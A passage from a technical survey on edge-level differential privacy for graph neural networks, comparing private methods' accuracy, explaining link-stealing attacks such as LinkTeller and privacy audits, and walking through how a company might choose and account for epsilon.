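| Edges | 2,117,924 | 46,233,380 | 80,966,832 |
| Edges per node | 80 | 396 | 45 |
| Edge-free baseline | 50.8% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| Noise on the graph | 50.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| GAP | 76.3% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| GAP without noise | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Share of the gain GAP keeps | 87% | 96% | 63% |

On all three graphs, GAP is more accurate than a model that ignores the edges. Adding noise to the graph itself beats that model only on Reddit, by about two points, because most edges in a noisy graph are fake. By the odds formula, at epsilon = 4, about 14% of the edges in a noisy copy of the Facebook graph are real, compared with about 16% on Reddit and 0.14% on Amazon, which is huge and sparse. A GNN trained on the noisy Amazon graph averages each product with hundreds of unrelated ones for every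 real link, and it does worse than the model that ignores the edges.

The accuracy gap between GAP and its noiseless version also depends on the graph. On Reddit it is down to one point at epsilon = 2, while on Amazon it is still about five points at epsilon = 8. Removing GAP's encoder, which shrinks the features before GAP adds noise, lowers accuracy at epsilon = 1 by about 20 points on Facebook, but by only 5 on Amazon and 2 on Reddit.

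### Newer results

Zheng and Li compared their method, CARIBOU, with GAP, with the decoupled model of Chien and colleagues, and with a baseline that adds noise to the graph. They trained on only 10% of the nodes. The table gives their averages over three runs at epsilon = 4. Computers is a graph of products that customers buy together, and PubMed and Cora are citation graphs.

| | Facebook | Computers | PubMed | Cora |
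|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges per node | 80 | 37 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Edge-free baseline | 51.1% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| Noise on the graph | 50.3% | 79.1% | 85.8% | 63.3% |
| GAP | 73.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Decoupled model | 73.3% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| CARIBOU | 73.9% | 92.2% | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Best model without noise | 86.4% | 92.8% | 89.9% | 88.4% |

The Facebook column is a useful check on GAP because a competing team ran the method with far fewer labels and still came within three points of the original result. The share of the gain that GAP keeps depends on the non-private reference. It keeps 83% measured against its own noiseless version (78.3% here), but 64% measured against the decoupled model, which reaches 86.4% without noise. A company deciding whether to add privacy should compare the private model with the one it would otherwise deploy.

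CARIBOU's result on Cora is harder to explain. At epsilon = 1 it scores 84.3%, more than 11 points above the baseline, on a graph with about four links per paper. The noise required by its own formulas looks too large for such a high score. Some papers in Cora have a single link, so one citation can move the vectors by 0.97 × C × a, where C is the contraction factor and a is the weight on links. A typical paper's links together contribute a vector of length at most about C × a in one round. Even for a single round, epsilon = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2 times the sensitivity, so across a vector's 16 numbers the noise is about 12 times as long as the links' contribution.

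CARIBOU may learn more from the features than the baseline network does, or the experiments may have added less noise than the formulas require. Running CARIBOU with a = 0, which removes the links, would show how much of the 11 points comes from the links.

*EdgeRefine* has no edge-free baseline. Its experiments cover four graphs with 2,708 to 7,650 nodes, three GNN architectures and epsilons from 0.5 to 3.5, and train on half of the nodes. On Cora, the three architectures reach about 75–76%, 72–73% and 66–69% accuracy. Zheng and Li's edge-free baseline reached 72.9%, also on Cora, with a fifth as many training nodes. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that EdgeRefine gains much from the edges.

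Its other results are consistent with this. Accuracy stays flat up to epsilon = 9. At epsilon = 2, keeping 50% of the original number of edges instead of 1% lowers accuracy by 4 to 14 points for all three architectures.

The paper also introduces a "privacy-utility balance index", which multiplies the average share of noise-free accuracy a model keeps by a penalty for any drop in accuracy as epsilon grows. A model that doesn't use the links has the same accuracy at every epsilon, so it gets no penalty. If a noise-free GNN reaches 85% on Cora, a link-free baseline with 72.9% accuracy would have an index of 0.86. EdgeRefine's three architectures score 0.90, 0.83 and 0.79 on that graph, and all three rank above every competing method on the index.

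*Edge Private Graph Neural Networks with Singular Value Perturbation* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Eclipse, which adds noise to a graph's singular values. It reports scores up to 46% higher than those of LapGraph and LPGNet at epsilons below 4, but at most 5% higher than those of a features-only model at epsilons below 1. The smaller figure is the better measure of how much the links help under a strict privacy budget, because a competitor that has fallen below the features-only baseline is easy to beat. Eclipse also leaves the graph's main patterns unprotected, so even the 5% gain comes with a weaker guarantee than the stated one.

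GCON needs a separate comparison because its guarantee, unlike GAP's, doesn't cover the links it uses to make a prediction. If GCON is more accurate than GAP at the same epsilon, some of the difference may come from that gap in protection. GCON also trains on unlabelled people, using labels that its encoder predicts. Training on all 10,000 people in the example network instead of 1,000 would reduce the random term's effect on the weights to about a tenth. However, the encoder predicts the extra labels from features alone, so they mostly repeat information already available to the edge-free baseline.

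### Who loses most

The noise added to a person's sum is the same size whether they have 3 friends or 300, so privacy reduces accuracy most for people with few links. A short proof shows that no edge-level method can avoid this.

Suppose that Finn has one friend, that friends always share a label, that the two possible labels are equally common, and that Finn's features reveal nothing. An ordinary GNN can copy his friend's label and always be right. Without the friendship, any model has to guess and is wrong half the time. With delta = 0, adding the friendship can shrink the probability of a wrong answer by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. By group privacy, a person with d friends gets the same bound with dε in place of ε, so

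$$\text{accuracy}\le 1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d\varepsilon}.$$

For Finn, that means at most 70% at epsilon = 0.5, 82% at epsilon = 1 and 99% at epsilon = 4. No algorithm can do better if its guarantee covers Finn's own prediction. The limit does not apply to GCON, but only because GCON's guarantee excludes that prediction.

Real methods are less accurate than the limit allows. The next table assumes one round of GAP, in which each friend has the same label as the person 80% of the time. Each friend's vector points one way for one label and the opposite way for the other. The classifier is given that direction, and the person's own features again carry no information about the label. To protect a whole friendship at delta = 0.000001, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.0 at epsilon = 4 and 7.6 at epsilon = 1.

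| Friends | No noise | Epsilon = 4 | Epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 96% | 77% |
| 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

At epsilon = 4, the noise in the example network has little effect on accuracy for someone with an average number of friends, but lowers it by 18 points for someone with one friend. This loss barely shows in the overall accuracy. If friendships were random, only about 100 of the 10,000 people would have three friends or fewer, and their losses would lower the average by less than 0.2 points. Friend counts in real social networks vary far more, so many more people would be affected. A company can check for such losses by measuring accuracy separately for people with few friends, but the results are computed from the true friend counts and need noise before publication.

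One remedy is to use the edge-free prediction for people with few friends, but this requires a noisy friend count, because a rule based on the true count would leak it. GAP's output alone doesn't show who these people are, because GAP scales every noisy sum to length 1. This removes the main clue to whether a vector comes from 300 friends or almost entirely from noise. Sajadmanesh and colleagues chose this scaling because it worked better than clipping in their tests.

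### What else drives the cost

Links help GAP only if people's labels are related to their friends' labels. If friends share a label 60% of the time instead of 80%, accuracy with ten friends is 73% without noise and about 60% at epsilon = 1. At 50%, links don't improve accuracy, so adding noise doesn't reduce it.

The better node features predict the labels on their own, the less accuracy a model can lose to edge-level privacy. On PubMed, the edge-free baseline is only 5 points below the best non-private model, so a private method that ignored every citation would still look accurate. On Facebook the gap is 35 points, because a student's gender, major and housing are weak predictors of class year, while friends tend to be in the same year.

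**Number of nodes.** As an earlier section showed, adding noise to the graph reduces accuracy much more in a larger network, but network size hardly affects GAP. More labelled nodes help any method, since a classifier can average the noise over more examples.

**Number of hops.** Each extra round requires more noise, so in GAP's experiments with one to five rounds, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. The best number of rounds was smaller at epsilon = 1 than at epsilon = 4. In the extreme case, Zheng and Li's eight-node chain graphs, GAP without noise classified every node correctly with 15 rounds, but with noise it did barely better than guessing even at epsilon = 32.

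### How comparisons mislead

**One epsilon can mean different guarantees.** A reported epsilon of 4 means about 5.8 per friendship for GAP, as explained earlier, but 4 for CARIBOU and GCON. To offer epsilon = 4 per friendship, GAP would have to run at a reported epsilon of about 2.8. Zheng and Li report that GAP's accuracy on Facebook falls from 73.6% at epsilon = 4 to 71.7% at epsilon = 2, so the correction would lower its accuracy by one or two points.

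The difference is larger between local and central methods. *EdgeRefine* describes its method as local, although one client holds the whole graph. It compares that method with Blink, which is local. In Blink, two people report on each friendship, so a stated epsilon of 2.5 means 5 per friendship. Blink has a looser budget but a much harder task, and a chart with a single epsilon axis doesn't show either difference.

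Small citation graphs are poor stand-ins for private networks. Cora has 2,708 papers, and its citations are public. At epsilon = 4, randomised response adds about 49 false edges per paper on Cora, compared with about 32,000 per product on the much larger Amazon graph, so Cora makes methods that add noise to the graph look better than they would on a large network. Cora also puts GAP at a disadvantage because it has only four links per paper. Neither result is a good guide to accuracy on a network with millions of people and 100 friends each.

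**Small test sets make small differences in accuracy unreliable.** A quarter of Cora is 677 papers, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of test papers alone. The smallest chain graph has 32 test nodes, so one node changes accuracy by about 3 points. *EdgeRefine* reports two accuracies for the same architecture on Cora at epsilon = 0.5, about 75% averaged over five runs and 80.7% averaged over three. That gap is larger than many of the differences that papers present as progress.

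The same paper handles the problem better in another comparison, but misreads the result. On a graph of Amazon products, one architecture scored higher with EdgeRefine than without noise. Repeating the comparison with eight random seeds gave averages of 44.5% with EdgeRefine and 34.1% without, with a p-value of 0.226. The paper concludes that the two are statistically equivalent, but the test is too weak to establish that. The standard deviations are 19 and 14 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 7 points with EdgeRefine to a gain of about 28.

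Zheng and Li's main table lists the best of three runs, which inflates the results. The averages used above come from their appendix. In the main table, GAP's row for epsilon = 4 is identical to its row for epsilon = 1, and its "best" score on Facebook, 68.5%, is below its average of 73.6%. The repeated row is probably a copying error, and it makes CARIBOU's lead look larger.

An accuracy comparison depends on how the competing methods are run. In the experiments of *EdgeRefine*, LapGraph's noisy copy of DBLP at epsilon = 3.5 has about 244,000 edges, roughly what plain randomised response would leave. LapGraph should keep about as many edges as the original graph, which has 3,528. LapGraph's low accuracy in these experiments may therefore come from how the team ran it, not from the method itself.

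### The cost of tuning

Every method in this section has settings to choose, such as the number of rounds. Researchers usually train many versions and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out nodes. Training each version uses the edges again, and the paper states only the epsilon of the winning run. This harms nobody on a public benchmark, but a company that followed the same procedure on its own network would have a much larger total epsilon.

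Zheng and Li tried up to 15 values for the number of rounds and two sizes for the vectors, or up to 30 combinations before counting CARIBOU's other three settings. If a company ran all 30 on its private graph at epsilon = 1 each, the total epsilon under the Rényi rule would be about 5.9. To keep the total at 1, each run would need about 5.5 times as much noise, and the accuracies in the paper would no longer apply.

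Some tuning uses no privacy budget. Under edge-level privacy the features and labels are public, so a company can try any number of encoders as long as it evaluates them without using the links. With GAP, it can also tune the classifier on the stored sums.

The company can tune the number of rounds the same way. It computes five noisy rounds, trains classifiers on the first round, the first two and so on, and keeps the best one. The total epsilon is that of a single five-round run. However, the noise has to be large enough for five rounds even if two turn out to be best, which makes it about 58% larger than a two-round run would need. The company could instead choose the settings on a similar public graph and run once on the private one. Choosing them this way uses none of the privacy budget, but they may not suit the private graph, since the best number of rounds depends on how many links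 people have and how alike their friends are.

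## Testing the protection with attacks and audits

An attack tests whether someone could use a model's output to find real links. An audit tests whether a program satisfies its stated epsilon. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) separates the two. A method can pass one test and fail the other. EdgeRand satisfies its guarantee at epsilon = 7, yet an attacker could still rebuild almost all of a 100-node piece of Cora. EdgeRefine, as written, has no finite epsilon, but the edge count it leaks reveals almost nothing about whether Ana and Ben are linked.

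### Stealing links from an unprotected model

He et al. (2021) used link-stealing attacks that infer a link between two nodes when their predictions or features are similar. In some versions, the attacker also knows part of the graph or has a similar graph to train the attack on.

*LinkTeller* uses a more direct clue, influence, which is the effect that changing one person's features has on another person's prediction. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo from the first section have features 1, 2 and 4, and each of two layers adds a person's own number to their friends' numbers and halves the total. The attacker requests everyone's prediction, then requests it again with Ana's feature raised by 1%, from 1 to 1.01. Ben's prediction rises by 0.005 and Cleo's by 0.0025. Dividing these by the 0.01 increase in Ana's feature gives her an influence of 0.5 on Ben and 0.25 on Cleo, so the attacker guesses that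 Ben is Ana's friend.

With one layer, Cleo's result wouldn't change. *LinkTeller* proves that in a graph convolutional network (a common type of GNN) with k layers, nodes more than k steps apart have no influence on each other. Within k steps, a strong influence is good evidence of a link but not proof. In the example, Ana would also have an influence of 0.5 on a stranger who shared two friends with her.

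The attacker repeats this for everyone in a group, ranks the pairs by influence, and predicts that the top pairs are friends. The attacker guesses the group's density to decide how many pairs to pick. A group of 500 people takes about 500 requests.

The *LinkTeller* team trained a network on Spanish Twitch users and attacked its predictions for users in other countries. They also attacked models of protein interactions and Flickr images. Each target group had 500 nodes, chosen at random from the whole graph, from nodes with few links, or from nodes with many. The table gives precision and then recall, the share of real links that the attack finds, for an attacker who knows the density to one significant digit.

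| Graph | Nodes with few links | Random nodes | Nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 79%, 93% | 72%, 79% | 90%, 66% |
| Twitch, France | 93%, 93% | 84%, 78% | 83%, 81% |
| Protein interactions | 99%, 89% | 90%, 92% | 98%, 85% |

Random guessing among the Russian users with few friends would be right about once in 6,000 tries. Misestimating the density does limited harm to the attack. For randomly chosen Russian users, an attacker who assumes half the true density gets 88% precision and 48% recall, and one who assumes twice the true density gets 44% precision and 95% recall.

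Two similarity attacks from He and colleagues never exceeded 2.5% precision on these three graphs. They did better when a model made predictions for the graph it was trained on, but *LinkTeller* was still more effective there.

### Attacking a noisy copy of the graph

*LinkTeller* also covers attacks on models trained with EdgeRand and LapGraph, and concludes that these defences do not always hold at epsilons above 5. The reason is easiest to see for EdgeRand, where every prediction comes from the noisy copy of the graph, so an attacker can at best recover that copy. The next table shows how often such an attacker would be right to infer a real link from a link in the copy. It uses the densities of two groups of Russian users and assumes that links are independent.

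| Epsilon | Users with few friends (density 0.017%) | Users with many friends (density 1.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 68% |
| 7 | 16% | 94% |
| 10 | 79% | 99.7% |

A real attack recovers the copy imperfectly, so its precision should usually be lower. The figures for LapGraph would be similar.

The model's accuracy recovers over the same range because the GNN learns from the same edges the attacker is trying to infer. The topology inference tests on Cora showed the same pattern. In a densely linked group, a model trained with EdgeRand therefore tends to become accurate only once it is also easy to attack.

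A service can stop this attack without adding noise by refusing to make predictions from altered features. If it has to accept them, *LinkTeller* suggests looking for repeated requests about the same group in which one person's features change slightly, or limiting the number of requests. Neither measure comes with a guarantee, and an attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

### Which links are easiest to find

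In the Russian results, people with many friends seem safer mostly because of the experiment's design. The attack found 66% of their friendships and 93% of those among people with few friends. But the density of the group with many friends was rounded from 1.4% to 1%, so the attacker named about 1,250 pairs in a group with about 1,700 friendships. Even a perfect attack would have found only about 70% of those friendships. The group with few friends contained only about 21 friendships, so one or two lucky guesses change its result by several points.

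The Flickr results are better evidence that some links are more exposed than others. When the attacker knew the density to one digit, precision was 51% for images with at most 15 links, 34% for random images and 18% for images with at least 30. This is plausibly because many GNNs average over a node's neighbours, so one neighbour out of three moves the average ten times as much as one out of 30.

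Noise on the sums, as in GAP, can also leave people unequally exposed. Suppose an attacker sees Cleo's noisy sum, with a noise standard deviation of 2.0 per number, and wants to know whether Ben's vector is in it. The best simple test measures how far the sum points in Ben's direction. Ben's vector adds 1 to that measurement. If Cleo has no other friends, the measurement has a standard deviation of 2, all from the noise. If she has 300 other friends whose 16-number vectors point in random directions, their scatter raises the standard deviation to 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detects the friendship 12.6% of the time in the first case and 7.6% in the second.

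Epsilon is the same in both cases because the definition also covers an attacker who already knows Cleo's 300 other friends and can subtract their vectors. Real attackers rarely know that much, so people with few links are likely to be the most exposed in practice. Their predictions also lose the most accuracy to noise.

### How an audit works

An audit doesn't need a realistic attacker. The auditor chooses the graph, knows every edge but one, and runs the program as often as necessary. Fatima and colleagues audited two programs that release a private copy of a graph, plain randomised response and PrivGraph, in these steps:

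1. Take a graph, pick one of its edges, and make a second graph without that edge.
2. Run the program 10,000 times on each graph.
3. Use 6,000 of the runs on each graph to train a rule that guesses, from the output alone, which graph went in. Use another 2,000 to set the rule's threshold, then freeze the rule.
4. Apply the rule to the last 2,000 runs on each graph and count how often it answers "with the edge".
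5. Calculate a lower confidence bound $L$ on the true-positive rate and an upper confidence bound $U$ on the false-positive rate. Both bounds hold together with 95% confidence.
6. Calculate the reading, a lower bound on the program's real epsilon:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LB}}=\max\left\{0,\ \ln\frac{L}{U},\ \ln\frac{1-U}{1-L}\right\}.$$

The formula rearranges the two limits on a yes-or-no test from an earlier section, with delta set to 0.

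For randomised response at epsilon = 1, the obvious attack is to answer "with the edge" whenever the released graph contains it. This should happen in 73.1% of the runs with the edge and 26.9% of the runs without it. With 2,000 runs of each kind, the lower bound on the first rate is about 71.1% and the upper bound on the second is about 28.9%, so the audit's estimate of epsilon is ln(71.1/28.9), or 0.90. The estimate is 0.10 below the true value because the bounds allow for chance.

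The rule has to be fixed before the final runs, because a search over many thresholds will find patterns in noise. Suppose some score has the same distribution on both graphs. The three highest scores will still all come from the graph with the edge about one time in eight, and a threshold just below them would seem to pick out only that graph until it was tested on fresh runs.

Fatima and colleagues repeated the procedure for 30 edges in each of two small networks, a karate club (34 members, 78 friendships) and an email network (101 people, 745 links). The table shows the karate club results for the rule that only checks whether the edge is in the output.

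| Stated epsilon | Randomised response, average | Randomised response, highest of 30 | PrivGraph, average | PrivGraph, highest of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.98 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 5.02 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 6.30 | 6.30 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The number of runs limits the readings for randomised response to 6.30. At epsilon = 15, randomised response flips an entry about once in 3.3 million runs, so the rule made no mistakes in 2,000 runs. With no mistakes, the bounds are 99.82% and 0.18%, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is 6.295. An auditor would need about 12 million measuring runs per graph to get a reading of 15.

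The highest reading at epsilon = 5 is 5.02, which exceeds epsilon by chance, not because of a violation. Randomised response should flip the entry in about 13 of 2,000 runs, and the formula gives 5.02 if the entry flipped only six times on one of the two graphs. A count this low has about a 4% chance of occurring for each edge, and about a 70% chance of occurring at least once among 30 edges. The 95% confidence applies to each edge separately. If the bounds covered all 30 edges at once, the same count would give a reading of about 4.7.

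Fatima and colleagues also tried two rules that ignore the edge itself and look at the graph around it. One uses standard statistics, such as the number of shared neighbours, and the other is a small GNN. Randomised response treats every pair independently, so the surrounding graph carries no information about the edge, and both rules gave readings of almost exactly zero. This is a useful check that the procedure doesn't produce false signs of a leak. PrivGraph rebuilds the graph from noisy summaries, so an edge can affect the graph around it. For PrivGraph at epsilon = 5 on the karate club graph, the average reading was 0.19 with the GNN and 0.07 with the standard statistics.

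PrivGraph's readings also varied between edges, and at epsilon = 15 the highest was twice the average. With randomised response, any difference between edges is due to chance, because each edge has the same probability of being flipped.

### Why a low reading certifies nothing

On the email network, every PrivGraph reading was zero at every epsilon up to 15. Fatima and colleagues tested 30 of the 745 links, and a different link or network might leak more, so PrivGraph's real epsilon could still be well above zero, or even above 15.

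None of the three rules counts links between whole communities. A rule that did might also give a much higher reading, provided that PrivGraph formed similar communities in each run. PrivGraph spends a third of its budget on noisy link counts, so at epsilon = 15 the noise on the number of links between two communities has a scale of only 0.2, while one link changes that number by 1.

Some leaks are too rare for an audit to detect. The program in the first section that prints each friendship with a probability of one in a thousand has no finite epsilon when delta = 0. In 2,000 runs, it would print Ana and Ben's friendship about twice. That is too few for the confidence bounds to rule out chance, so the audit would give an epsilon of zero.

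Zheng and colleagues tested CARIBOU with two membership inference attacks, which they describe as privacy auditing, and report that it resists them. This is encouraging, but it can't confirm the stated epsilon, because a stronger attack might succeed. Their guarantee therefore rests on a theorem. They also cite earlier findings that attacks are no more successful against GNNs with more layers, which led them to suspect that the usual calculation, in which each layer adds to the privacy loss, was too pessimistic.

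### A stated guarantee that failed

A high reading, in contrast, can disprove a privacy guarantee, because the guarantee must hold for every pair of adjacent graphs and one violation is enough to break it. D'Silva and colleagues audited the released code of PrivDPR, which produces a synthetic graph with a stated node-level epsilon of 0.1 and delta of 0.00001. PrivDPR defines two graphs as adjacent if they differ only in one person's links, all of which may change.

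PrivDPR's results gave reason to doubt its privacy guarantee. The method trains a neural network to reproduce a measure of how central each node is, adds noise to the gradients, and samples a new graph from what the network has learned. Its output was far more useful than that of other node-level methods and about as useful as that of some edge-level ones. Hiding all of a person's links, as node-level privacy requires, normally reduces accuracy much more.

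D'Silva and colleagues began with a star, a graph in which one person is linked to everyone else and there are no other links. Removing that person's links leaves an empty graph. PrivDPR consistently returned an empty graph for the empty input and a non-empty one for the star, so anyone who saw the output could tell which input had produced it. Because this result could be dismissed on the grounds that nobody analyses an empty network, they then tested pairs where PrivDPR was more likely to hide the difference.

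In one pair, the star was inside a random graph, which had 26,099 edges with the person's links and 25,100 without them, a difference of under 4%. In other pairs, both graphs were connected. Two real networks were also used, one of retweets and one from the social network Anybeat, with the links of the best-connected user removed. For all six pairs, the number of edges in the output gave a reading above 0.1, with 99% confidence for each pair.

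Comparing the code with plain Laplace noise on the edge count shows how far it was from its guarantee. In a graph of 1,998 people, one person can account for 1,997 edges, so a node-level epsilon of 0.1 would need noise with a scale of about 20,000. With that much noise, nobody could reliably tell a graph with 26,099 edges from one with 25,100.

D'Silva and colleagues used only 200 runs per graph to choose the rule and 200 to measure it. That can't give an epsilon reading above 3.6, but it is enough to disprove a claimed epsilon of 0.1. The choice of statistic mattered more. The highest centrality score in the output revealed no violation on the pair with 26,099 edges, and neither did the highest number of links for any node on Anybeat. An auditor who had tried only those statistics would have found nothing wrong, so the paper recommends using a varied set.

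The audit disproves the guarantee for the released code. It doesn't show whether the mistake is in the code or in the proof.

### Faults that an audit can find

Audits can reveal faults such as coding errors, wrong settings and mistakes in adding up privacy loss, according to D'Silva and colleagues, who cite a 2026 audit of Apple's differential privacy software that reported bugs and misconfigurations. In graph learning, an auditor who knows the common mistakes can pick graphs that expose them. The table shows the readings to expect from programs with a stated epsilon of 1, calculated with the formula above for 2,000 measuring runs per graph.

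| Fault | Pair of graphs | Rule | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the output depends on the exact edge count, as in EdgeRefine | 50,000 friendships and 49,999 | Does the output have 500 edges? | 6.3 |
| The program randomises a pair's two cells separately | Any graph, with and without Ben and Cleo's friendship | Do both cells contain a 1? | 1.8 |
| People with fewer than 10 neighbours lose all their links, as in the second version of VESPER | Ben has 10 neighbours or nine | Does Ben's noisy vector point the same way as his neighbours' vectors? | 1.4 |
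| The program uses the same random numbers in every run | Any graph, with and without the friendship | Is the output identical to the one for the graph with the friendship? | 6.3 |

These audits can take little computing time. The guarantee has to hold for every graph, so a graph of five people is enough if it triggers the fault. Fatima and colleagues needed about 10 hours on 15 processor cores for an email network of 101 people, and training a full GNN thousands of times on 10,000 people would take far longer. With GAP, the auditor can also skip the training and test only the noisy sums, because everything after them is post-processing. This is safe only if the later code doesn't read the edges again, which the auditor has to check separately.

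CARIBOU would be a good candidate for a targeted audit, because its noise depends on the smallest number of neighbours that anyone has. If that minimum is 10 and Ben loses one of his 10 neighbours, it drops to 9, and a program that follows the formulas would add more noise to everybody's vectors. An auditor who compares the scatter of the vectors across the whole network should easily see even a small change in the noise. An attack that uses only Ben's and Cleo's vectors would miss this leak.

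An audit should test what the company releases. The privacy proof for the link prediction method DPLP covers only the model's weights, so it would be possible for an audit of the weights to find nothing wrong and for an audit of the scores to return the highest epsilon it can report.

Gaussian noise makes some faults hard to find. Suppose a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.35 to one round of sums, which gives epsilon = 1 for a directed edge at delta = 0.000001. If a company uses this program to protect mutual friendships, each of which counts as two directed edges, the real epsilon is about 1.4. The extra leakage appears only in very rare outputs. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% detects a friendship about 2% of the time, so the audit's estimate of epsilon can't exceed 0.7. This is below the claimed value of 1, so the audit misses the mistake.

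The auditor can find it by testing the whole curve of true-positive against false-positive rates instead of a single epsilon. At a false-positive rate of 50%, a test can detect a directed edge at most 57.4% of the time under the stated noise. For a friendship, the best test reaches 60.4%. With 10,000 measurement runs per graph, each rate is accurate to about one percentage point, which is enough to detect the three-point difference.

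## Choosing epsilon and accounting for it

An audit can show that a program leaks more than its stated epsilon allows, but it can't show what the stated epsilon should have been. That depends on how much harm a revealed link could do and how much the model gains from links. The following procedure keeps those two questions apart:

1. Fix the protected unit and list everything the guarantee treats as public.
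2. Set the largest acceptable rise in an attacker's belief about a link, both for an ordinary pair and for a pair the attacker already suspects.
3. Convert each limit into an epsilon. The smaller one is the ceiling for everything the company releases, taken together.
4. Find the lowest epsilon at which the model clearly beats the edge-free baseline.
5. If that epsilon is above the ceiling, change the method or release less. If neither helps, don't release the model.

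The ceiling on epsilon comes before the accuracy test because a company that looks at accuracy first will be tempted to pick the epsilon that gives the accuracy it wants and then argue that this epsilon is safe.

### The ceiling for the example network

Suppose the company wants to send cancellation predictions to a marketing partner. The protected unit is one mutual friendship. The guarantee treats network membership, members' features and their subscription records as public.

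One possible limit is that nobody should become more than 2% sure that two randomly chosen people are friends. At the network's density of 0.1%, the odds formula gives an epsilon of 3.0. Another possible limit is that someone who is 50% sure about a particular friendship should not become more than 73% sure, which gives an epsilon of 1.0.

The ceiling on epsilon should be 1, because a ceiling of 3 protects people much less. At epsilon = 3, the 50% suspicion could rise to 95%, and the 5% probability in the earlier example of two people who share a school and a year of birth could rise to 51%. At epsilon = 1, that 5% could rise to at most 12.5%.

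A positive delta slightly lowers the largest epsilon that can be used. With delta = 0.000001, epsilon must be at most 0.85 for the 73% limit to hold except with a probability of one in 100,000.

### The lowest useful epsilon

Suppose features alone predict cancellations correctly for 76% of people, the two labels are equally common, and everyone has 10 friends. The company considers a single round of GAP with delta = 0.000001 and a reduced form of LPGNet. The reduced LPGNet stores, for each person, the number of friends the encoder expects to stay minus the number it expects to cancel. One friendship changes two of these numbers by 1 each, so Laplace noise with scale 2/epsilon protects it with delta = 0.

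The table shows the estimated accuracy of a classifier that optimally combines a person's features with the noisy result, assuming that the encoder's guess for a friend matches the person's own label 65% of the time.

| Epsilon | GAP | One number per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 78% |
| 1 | 77% | 82% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 84% | 87% |
| No noise | 87% | 87% |

A model "clearly beats" the baseline if it gains more than chance could explain. If the company tests on its 1,000 labelled people and the two models disagree about one person in ten, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so a gain of less than two points could be luck. By this test, GAP needs an epsilon of about 1.5, which is above the ceiling. The other method needs only about 0.5, so changing the method solves the problem here. With seven classes instead of two, the other method would need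 more noisy numbers per person and might lose its advantage.

The company can't fill in such a table by training at every epsilon on the real friendships, because each run would use up privacy budget. The US Census Bureau had the same problem with the 2020 census. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) explains that settings tuned on the confidential data would leak information about that data, so the Bureau tuned on data from 2010. A social network can't simply use last year's data, because most of last year's friendships still exist.

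The company can, however, get the information it needs with a small part of its epsilon. The table depends mainly on the 65% figure, which the company can estimate by going through the friends of its labelled people, about 10,000 in all, and counting how many of the encoder's guesses match the labelled person's own label. One friendship changes this count by at most 2, so at epsilon = 0.05 the noise has a standard deviation of 57 on a count of about 6,500. A noisy count of all these friends uses another 0.05. That leaves 0.9 for the stored numbers, and the expected accuracy is still about 82%.

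### Twelve retrainings in a year

Suppose the company wants a new model every month. A friendship that lasts all year is in the data for all twelve runs, so their combined epsilon must not exceed 1. The next table shows one round of GAP under the two ways of adding up privacy loss, with a total delta of 0.000001 wherever the total epsilon is 1.

| | Basic composition | Rényi accounting |
|---|---|---|
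| Yearly total if each run has epsilon = 1 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Epsilon per run if the yearly total is 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation of the noise if the yearly total is 1 | 97 | 26 |

Rényi accounting cuts the noise to about a quarter without weakening the guarantee, but the monthly model is still too noisy to be useful. For someone with 10 friends, the true difference between the two groups of friends is about 3, while the noise has a standard deviation of 26. Laplace noise is no better. Its standard deviation is 2.8 for one run, compared with 7.6 for Gaussian noise, but under basic composition it grows in proportion to the number of runs and reaches 34 with twelve. Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of runs and is smaller from eight runs onwards.

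The company can avoid this by reading the friendships less often. It can compute the noisy numbers once a year, store them, and retrain its classifier on them every month with new subscription records. The retraining is post-processing, so it uses no additional epsilon. If the company refreshes the numbers twice a year, each release gets an epsilon of 0.5, and accuracy falls to about 78%.

A yearly budget also covers only one year of a friendship. If the company starts a new budget of 1 every January, a friendship that lasts five years has a total epsilon of 5 by simple addition, and a 50% suspicion can rise to 99.3%. Budgets for different periods can be confusing to compare. Ted Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives the example of one system that protects a day of a user's data at epsilon = 0.2 and another that protects a month at epsilon = 3. The daily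 system is better at hiding what someone did on a single day, but its total for a month is 6 by simple addition, so the monthly system gives the better guarantee for the whole month.

*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) compares privacy-loss accounting to double-entry bookkeeping. A company can keep an actual ledger, with one line for every computation that uses the true friendships, including failed runs, counts used for tuning and statistics for internal dashboards that outsiders might see. The accounting for the 2020 census covers 72 years, until the National Archives releases the original records in 2092.

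A ledger should also record Rényi losses rather than epsilons, because converting each loss to an epsilon before adding can give a larger total. The Bureau tracks its budget with ρ, the Rényi loss divided by the order α, and gave 2.56 to the tables about people and 0.07 to those about housing units. Converting each to an epsilon with the simple Rényi formula at delta = 10⁻¹⁰ gives 17.9 and 2.6, for a total of 20.5. Adding first and converting 2.63 gives 18.2.

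### Other rules for choosing epsilon

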